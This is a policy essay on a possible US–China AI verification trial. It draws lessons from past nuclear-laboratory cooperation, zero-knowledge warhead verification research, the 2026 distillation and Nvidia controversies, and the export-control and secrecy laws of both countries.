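In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles, and some information about six other warheads.

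The committee completed its classified report in January 1999, concluding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors accused Lee of moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but did not charge him with espionage. A judge held him in solitary confinement and later apologised. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker considers his security violations egregious, but writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

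Scholars at Stanford University found that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and drew a number of unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had indeed obtained classified warhead information by espionage, including basic design information on the W-88. The panel thought this had probably sped up China's work, but that China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before cutting them.

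The informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop, so the joint projects cannot have been the source of that information. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and those earlier visits could have been the source, but Hecker cites no evidence that they were.

This distinction had no political effect. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, Hu Side told him that General Qian wanted a letter from the US government stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, found that his colleagues would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian had personal reasons to insist on the letter. Chinese media had repeated the charge that China's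 weapons designers owed their success to theft, and Hu said the charge had hurt both him and Qian.

The American laboratories did resume cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes, and they worked together to protect radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The link between the weapons laboratories never recovered. Planners of an AI trial could learn from Qian's demand by having both governments sign a statement at the start about what each expects to gain, since it would be much harder to get one after a scandal.

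### How much China gained from theft

Hecker argues that Americans overestimate how much theft contributed to China's nuclear progress. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, after the Soviet Union withdrew its help and while China had almost no scientific contact with the United States. It also made great progress after the laboratory programme ended. Its weapons academy now has 23,000 staff, facilities that resemble the main American ones, and a graduate school that had 1,266 students in 2021.

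In Hecker's view, the Chinese visitors were more interested in how Americans organised a weapons laboratory than in the details of any warhead. They saw how American scientists connected experiments with computer models and how the laboratories worked with universities. Chinese scientists who had trained in the United States later brought the same practices back to China.

This supports Hecker's claim that theft was not the main cause, but it also shows that contact had a downside. Knowing how to run a good laboratory may be more useful than a stolen drawing, and no classification rule protects that knowledge. Hecker suggests that it also lasts longer. He admits that public evidence does not show how much China's weapons programme gained from the stolen designs.

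The opposing view still has strong support in Congress. *Containment Breach*, a recent report by the House Select Committee on China, describes a "pervasive and deeply troubling pattern" of publicly funded American research with Chinese institutions tied to the defence industry, in fields including AI, semiconductors and nuclear science. Hecker finds the report alarmingly similar to Cox's and complains that it ignores how far China has already advanced. The report's supporters could reply that China's strength makes further help more dangerous.

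Visitors to an AI trial would learn something from watching skilled engineers at work, even without access to any secrets. They would see how their rivals look for cheating and what those rivals consider suspicious. Neither side could prevent this, but each might consider it a fair exchange because both would be learning.

### A Chinese method for checking warheads

Chinese nuclear scientists have studied how to allow inspections without revealing secrets. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to confirm that an object contains the nuclear material of a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. They work at the institute that hosted the 1998 demonstration.

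Their method builds on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The paper explains it with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door halfway round, which opens with a password. A woman who claims to know the password enters by the left or right passage while the inspector waits outside. The inspector calls out which passage she must return by. If she does not know the password, she has a 50% chance of already being on the correct side. Her chance of bluffing through 16 rounds is 1/2^16, or one in 65,536, and the inspector never hears the password.

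Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applied this idea to nuclear weapons. Inspectors would compare each warhead with a reference warhead without learning what either looked like. Lyu and colleagues object that the inspectors could not be sure the reference was real, and that it might leak secrets. They replace it with a neural network, in a procedure with four main steps:

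1. The inspectors aim a neutron source at the object. Neutrons split atoms of uranium-235, which release more neutrons.
2. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The host has filled 60% of the holes with rods, in a pattern the inspectors do not know, which scrambles any image of the object.
3. Behind the wall, 1,024 detectors count the neutrons by forming visible bubbles.
4. The neural network judges from the counts whether the object holds enough weapons-grade uranium.

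Lyu and colleagues chose the bubble detectors because they contain no electronics. With electronic equipment, each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a back door in it. China's internet regulator raised the same fear about Nvidia's chips a few months later. The neural network brings back part of the problem because it has to run on a computer. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the two sides train the software together and then seal it.

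So far the method exists only in simulation, and the paper gives no error rates. The fake warheads in its examples were also quite crude: one had uranium enriched to 49% instead of 96%, and another was missing 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium. The network would probably also accept loose pieces of uranium as a warhead if the quantity and enrichment were right. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that the design stays hidden, but it could let a host pass off a pile of metal as a weapon. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues have gone further with physical equipment. Their 2025 paper, *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, describes a system they built that hides an object's shape, and shows that it could both confirm a match and detect a mismatch.

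The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, describes the Chinese method as based on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists proposed jointly. The research paper cites two separate protocols, the one from 2014 and another that Yan Jie presented at a Chinese conference in 2017. But Yan and Glaser did collaborate directly on a review of the field in 2015.

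The news report also calls the institute a critical hub for nuclear weapons technology, but its president told Hecker in 1994 that it did no defence work. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese nuclear scientists take this kind of verification seriously, but weaker evidence that weapons designers do. According to The Star, the researchers have yet to convince China's military leaders that the system would not leak secrets.

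### Distrust in 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three others extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

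If the accusation is true, Chinese companies can learn a great deal from American models over the internet, without visiting a data centre. A trial that used a public model on an isolated rack would give them no new way to do so. But the accusation makes any cooperation harder to defend in Washington, as the Cox Report did.

The second source of suspicion is an alleged affair between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). News reports had alleged the affair and said that US intelligence agencies suspected the woman of working for the Chinese government, but Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports. President Trump said the FBI was investigating.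 Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security, and China denied trying to ensnare Huang.

Whatever the investigation finds, network taps and sealed rooms do not protect against this kind of approach. A two-month trial would bring engineers from both countries into daily contact, and some of them could face questions about it for years. Nvidia and its staff may now be especially wary of a project with Chinese visitors.

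Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion. Besides its complaints about Nvidia's H20 chip, it can point to public statements by former American officials. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu argued that AI talks show Americans where China is going, and that without them the United States would lose the ability to "understand [their] vulnerabilities, much less how to exploit it". The argument makes sense for an American audience, but it would confirm the fears of a Chinese security official deciding whether to let American engineers in. The visit by intelligence specialists to Lop Nur in 1990 would reinforce those fears.

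None of this has stopped the two governments from talking. Twelve days after the accusation of copying, they agreed to continue their AI dialogue. A week after Huang's resignation, Trump and Xi hugged briefly in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). However, talks and hugs risk much less than access to equipment. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, where the two countries once worked together in Beijing. Private experts still met near Beijing in July.

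Analysts disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the AI talks would produce substance only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the proposed alert system needs no strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Sun's reasoning fits a verification trial even better, because verification instruments are meant for people who do not believe each other. A trial would also suit the kind of cooperation that American and Chinese experts considered most likely at an unofficial meeting in Vienna in December 2025. According to the chair's summary in GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy*, that was cooperation on issues that are mainly technical or concern preventing incidents.

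### How far a host can limit its losses

Step 3 of the argument, that neither side can work out its possible losses, is only partly true. The 1988 experiment also began amid accusations of cheating, and the two governments dealt with them by controlling what the visitors could touch. The host of an AI experiment could control access more thoroughly by running a public model on machines with nothing else on them.

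Sabotage would then do fairly little damage. At the price mentioned earlier, 32 H100s would cost about $1 million. If the rack had no connection to any other system, sabotage could destroy those chips, but the damage would be unlikely to spread. The host could scrap the rack afterwards rather than search it for hidden devices.

The host can also limit how much information leaves the sealed room. With 60 sessions of 1,000 checks each, about 60,000 yes-or-no verdicts would come out at each site. In the worst case, a rigged machine could use them to smuggle out 7,500 bytes of secret data, roughly three pages of plain text. That is far too little for a model's weights but more than enough for an encryption key, so the host would have to keep every secret off the machines in the room.

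These limits do not cover what visitors see in the corridor or hear at dinner, or the political damage if someone later accuses a participant of spying. A written assessment might help with both. In 2004 Los Alamos listed the possible benefits, risks and precautions for each area in which it might work with China. If the planners of an AI trial did the same and kept a record of every visit, they could show these documents to a future congressional committee. The Cox Report suggests that such records may not be enough once a scandal has started.

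### Company secrets and the leader's interests

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments controlled the bombs and the test sites. The American weapons laboratories that worked with China were also government facilities, so the Department of Energy could approve or refuse a visit. But private companies own most advanced American chips and models, and the US government cannot simply order OpenAI to open a data centre to Chinese engineers. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies were missing from the official talks and that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

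The objection is weak for a first trial, because each government could buy 32 chips, put them in a public laboratory and run a model that anyone can download. But a trial with secret weights or in a working data centre would need a company's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the call for tools to pace AI development, but this did not commit them to admitting foreign inspectors. As Lim and Kok note, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on safety grounds in September 2026, but wrote in the same essay that America and the rest of the world would be in grave danger if China took the lead. Someone with both views could want verification and still oppose any trial that might help Chinese companies catch up.

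The country in the lead may also think it has less to gain, which was a problem for the nuclear laboratories. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China about 45, and Hecker accepts that China had more to learn from working together. That imbalance may help explain why Brooks could not persuade his colleagues to call the cooperation beneficial.

On the other hand, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about China's weapons complex when the programme ended. China's weapons academy, by contrast, had worked with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and a 2020 letter from the academy's president shows that they were still cooperating. The US lead in AI is also much narrower than its nuclear lead was; Lim and Kok describe China as only slightly behind. A narrow lead gives Washington more reason to find out what Chinese engineers can do,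 but also more reason to fear losing that lead. A trial on Ascend chips would give the Americans some of that knowledge, provided they granted Chinese engineers the equal access that the Department of Energy refused in 1994.

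## Whether export controls and secrecy laws rule a trial out

Even if both governments accepted the risks of a trial, their engineers would have to obey export and secrecy laws. The Soviet precedent suggests that these laws matter less than whether the rivalry behind them makes either government unwilling. Technology controls kept an American seismic station out of Obninsk around 1980. Far more sensitive equipment reached Semipalatinsk in 1988, although a Western embargo on high-technology sales to the Soviet Union was still in force.

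An official trial also has an advantage over a private one, because the governments that agreed to it would issue the licences.

### Which chips China may buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, ranks chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

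Since January 2026, American officials have reviewed licence applications for chip exports to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. For faster chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, officials start from a presumption of refusal.

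The conditions are strict even for an H200. The exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that China will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have. Military users may not have access. An independent laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. This testing is a small verification scheme, but it is one-sided because the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and be free of Chinese control.

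The relaxed policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China. Officials still presume they will deny a license if the chips would come from a third country or the buyer is a Chinese company operating abroad.

### The restrictions of November 2026

Chinese companies could get around these limits by renting American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The restriction also covers related software and technology.

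*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a rule requiring data centres abroad to identify their end users if they serve Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks dealers there are more likely to divert them.

The 32 H200s at the trial's American site would come to about 4% of the 12 million TPP threshold, so Chinese visitors could use them without approaching it. The rule matters more for a trial in a third country. Exporting the Nvidia servers to Singapore now requires a licence unless their owner has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter only has to report the shipment. Switzerland is not among the five countries, so an institute that wanted to avoid delay could hold the trial there, or let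 an American university own the servers in Singapore. A Chinese university could not easily own them in either place.

The November rule also removed a control that might have affected a later trial with secret weights. The Biden administration created the control, an export category for the weights of certain advanced models, in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. BIS can still tell a particular company in writing that an export needs a licence.

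### When a conversation counts as an export

American export law also applies to knowledge. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese citizen controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". "Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled product, such as the circuit layout of a chip. Seeing a server or running a program on it would not normally count. The restriction does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

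When BIS introduced its controls on AI chips in 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement. Older controls on semiconductor technology still covered some of the same knowledge. The organisers would need a lawyer to check the current rules before any visit, but ordinary contact between the teams should be legal.

These controls do not cover published information, meaning anything that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a public website or an open conference. The trial's open-weight model would qualify, as would the research papers on DiFR and any verification software released to everyone. Developers of some encryption software must notify the government first. An American laboratory could therefore share a new tap design with Chinese colleagues by publishing it, which would also let outsiders look for flaws.

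Engineers could easily overstep the exemption, which covers the plans for a tap but not the tap itself. If a Chinese visitor asked how to make the tap faster and an American answered with an unpublished technique, that answer might need a licence. A written list of permitted topics would help, though it would inhibit informal conversation.

### Blacklisted organisations and Huawei's chips

The choice of Chinese host could cause more trouble than the speed of the chips. American suppliers need a licence to send almost anything to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, even equipment they can freely sell to other Chinese buyers. The department added Huawei in 2019 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, in 2025. The Chinese government could avoid this problem by choosing a university that is not on the list.

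The trial's use of Ascend chips could also break American export rules. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced three of its Ascend 910 models in violation of those rules, and that anyone who used such a chip without permission, anywhere in the world, risked a penalty. BIS said it did not intend to punish people who obtained a chip only to analyse its capabilities, and gave destructive testing as an example. That might cover some of the trial's calibration, but American engineers would be unwise to rely on it for two months of work and would need written authorisation.

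China might also object to the setting, because its engineers would be showing American officials a rack of chips that the US government regards as probable evidence of lawbreaking. China could reasonably ask the US to promise that it would not use anything the American team learned during the trial for export control enforcement.

### Which American agencies could take part

Since 2011 Congress has used annual spending laws to bar NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. Either can proceed if Congress specifically authorises the work, or if the agency consults the FBI and certifies to Congress in advance that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The White House office would therefore be a poor choice to run a trial, but the restriction does not cover the Commerce or Energy Departments.

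A defence law passed in December 2024 bars Chinese citizens from all but the general-access areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Sandia's staff could still help to design a trial, but it would be simpler to put the American rack elsewhere.

The two countries have a general science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024 for five years. The State Department narrowed the new version to basic research and excluded work that would develop critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI, so a verification trial would fit awkwardly under it. But the agreement does not prohibit other cooperation, and the two governments could sign a separate document, as Shultz and Shevardnadze did in 1988.

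### Chinese secrecy and data laws

It is harder to know in advance what Chinese law prohibits because its main terms are broad. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence, and officials decide what belongs in each category. Since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents, data and objects related to "national security and interests" even if they are not marked secret. In theory, it could apply both to an American who wrote down how much power an Ascend chip used and to the Chinese engineer who supplied the figure.

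The Chinese host would need the security agencies to approve a list of permitted measurements before the visitors arrived. The approval would protect the Chinese staff more than the Americans, who could go home. In 2004, General Qian demanded a letter stating that the laboratories' past cooperation had been legal, which shows how much such a document can matter to a participant years later.

China's data rules are a smaller obstacle. Anyone who wants to send "important data" out of the country must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. But rules issued in March 2024 exempt data generated through academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A public model's answers to public prompts should qualify. Power readings and speed measurements probably would too, unless an authority classified the performance of Chinese chips as important data.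 An official trial might not count as academic cooperation, in which case the agreement should settle whether the data can leave China.

China's policy of encouraging domestic chips would affect a trial there that used American hardware. Because Chinese officials have issued warnings about the H20, a state laboratory that bought a rack of H200s for a trial might have to justify the purchase to the government.

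### The trial, element by element

The table applies both countries' rules to the trial described earlier. It assumes that the Chinese host is not on the Entity List.

| Element | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Each host's own chips, kept at home | Free | Free, but foreign visitors need approval |
| H200s taken to China for analysis | Licence | Customs and possibly a security check |
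| Blackwell chips taken to China | Barred in practice | Customs and possibly a security check |
| Simple taps | Free | Probably free |
| Taps with very fast programmable chips | Possibly a licence | Possibly a licence if they encrypt data |
| Public model, prompts and software | Free | Free |
| Unpublished chip designs | Licence likely | Approval, or barred if secret |
| Visiting engineers | Free if they receive no controlled technology | Approval; barred from state secrets |
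| American use of Ascend chips | Written authorisation | The host's permission |
| Published results | Free if unclassified | Free after a secrecy review |

A trial in which each side uses its own chips and published tools would face few legal obstacles, and small changes would remove the need for most of the remaining licences. For example, the traffic on each cable is light enough for an ordinary computer to hash, so the taps would not need the fast programmable chips that export rules control.

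The American team would not have to take H200s to China either. The model and prompts are public, so the team could send the selected records home and repeat the work there, but it would then miss the chance to rehearse using a sealed room. To keep that rehearsal, it could repeat the work in China on ordinary server processors. Three sessions a day would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, roughly half of what Cankaya estimates a few dozen such processors can do in a day.

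The second, stricter test is harder because it must run on the host's type of chip. Chinese engineers could operate the Ascend chips while the Americans watched, but then the Americans could no longer keep the host's declared answer from the people doing the check. It would be better for the US government to authorise the Americans to use the chips.

American law does not bar this version of the trial, and the US government, which would have to grant the most awkward permission, would already have agreed to take part. Chinese law does not clearly bar it, but the secrecy laws are so broad that no host could safely proceed without written approval. Universities acting alone would have a harder time in both countries. Using a working data centre or a model with secret weights would raise many more legal questions than using a public model on 32 chips.

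### Bills before Congress

Congress may tighten the rules within weeks. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed bills that would restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bills were not law as of 4 December.

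The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Neither would affect a trial that sent no advanced chips across a border.

The third, the Chip Security Act, deals with location checks. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of buildings and statements by companies as alternatives to a signal from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the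 bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision in November to require its own tracking software for some foreign customers makes his account more believable.

The inspections may be easier to evade than intended. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment first. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the point. A bilateral agreement that copied this wording would have the same weakness.

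### Whether Beijing would want relief first

The Chinese government could refuse to take part unless Washington relaxed its chip controls. It has not set this condition for a trial, but it has often complained about the controls. When lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials could also argue that it makes little sense to open a laboratory to a country that is trying to deprive that laboratory of equipment.

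Looser export controls on chips may now matter less to Beijing than they once did. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed version. Beijing would probably value looser controls on chipmaking machines more, because Huawei cannot make better Ascend chips without those machines.

Trump might find either kind of relief hard to deliver. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats already pressing him on export controls when he met Xi in September, and the new bills have Republican backing too. If the bills pass, he would have to go back to Congress before promising Blackwell chips in return for a trial. That would prevent a trial if Beijing insisted on relief. Otherwise, it might simplify the talks, since neither side could expect relief to come up.

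The 1988 US–Soviet experiment is an encouraging precedent because it continued despite a dispute over export controls. In 1987 Americans learned that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. President Reagan signed sanctions against the company on 23 August 1988, six days after the joint explosion in Nevada. The Soviet Union continued with the experiment and held the second explosion in September. The comparison is imperfect, because Moscow was seeking better relations and stood to gain arms reductions.

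### Whether Washington sees controls as a substitute

American officials may think they do not need an agreement if they can keep China behind. Export controls do not require China's consent or give Chinese engineers access to American laboratories. The January rule refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". An agreement on pacing AI would require the United States to limit itself too.

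Some of the same people are also in charge of both policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Scott Bessent, who heads the Treasury, has been the main American voice on the AI dialogue with China. Officials like him could coordinate a trial with the controls more easily than two rival departments could, but they could also decide that the controls were enough without a trial.

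Export controls are a poor substitute for a verifiable agreement if the danger also comes from American laboratories, because they do not slow training runs in the United States. They also do not answer Bessent's objection to a pause, which is that the Chinese would not pause. If the controls had given the United States a lead of many years, it could perhaps slow down safely by itself, but by most accounts the lead is much narrower, and smuggling continues. Supporters of tighter controls can reply that Washington has never enforced them properly, but even perfect enforcement would not show what China was doing with its Huawei Ascend chips.

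### Whether export-control tools could serve verification

Location checks are the obvious way the two policies might help each other. If the Chip Security Act passes and Commerce chooses electronic checks, companies could soon be running them on very many chips. Engineers would learn how often chips fail to reply and how owners try to cheat, at no cost to a verification programme. The servers that time chips' replies to detect smuggling could in principle also help confirm entries in a treaty's chip register.

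But a location reading precise enough to detect smuggling would usually be too rough to confirm that a chip is in its declared building. The law would also cover only American chips sent abroad, so it would not help Chinese inspectors count chips in Virginia or American inspectors count Huawei's Ascend chips in Guizhou.

The connection could also make the checks much less acceptable to China, whose internet regulator complained about American plans for tracking functions when it summoned Nvidia. According to Faisal, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits. A Chinese official who received the same software for arms control would have good reason to suspect that its reports would also reach BIS.

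The two countries could use the same timing method on a separate system. Each could run its own timing servers, with software that both had published and keys that neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department held. The agreement could forbid both sides from using the readings to enforce export rules. China would still have to believe that promise, so a first trial would do better to leave out location checks. The trial wouldn't need them, because engineers from both countries would be on site with the 32 chips.
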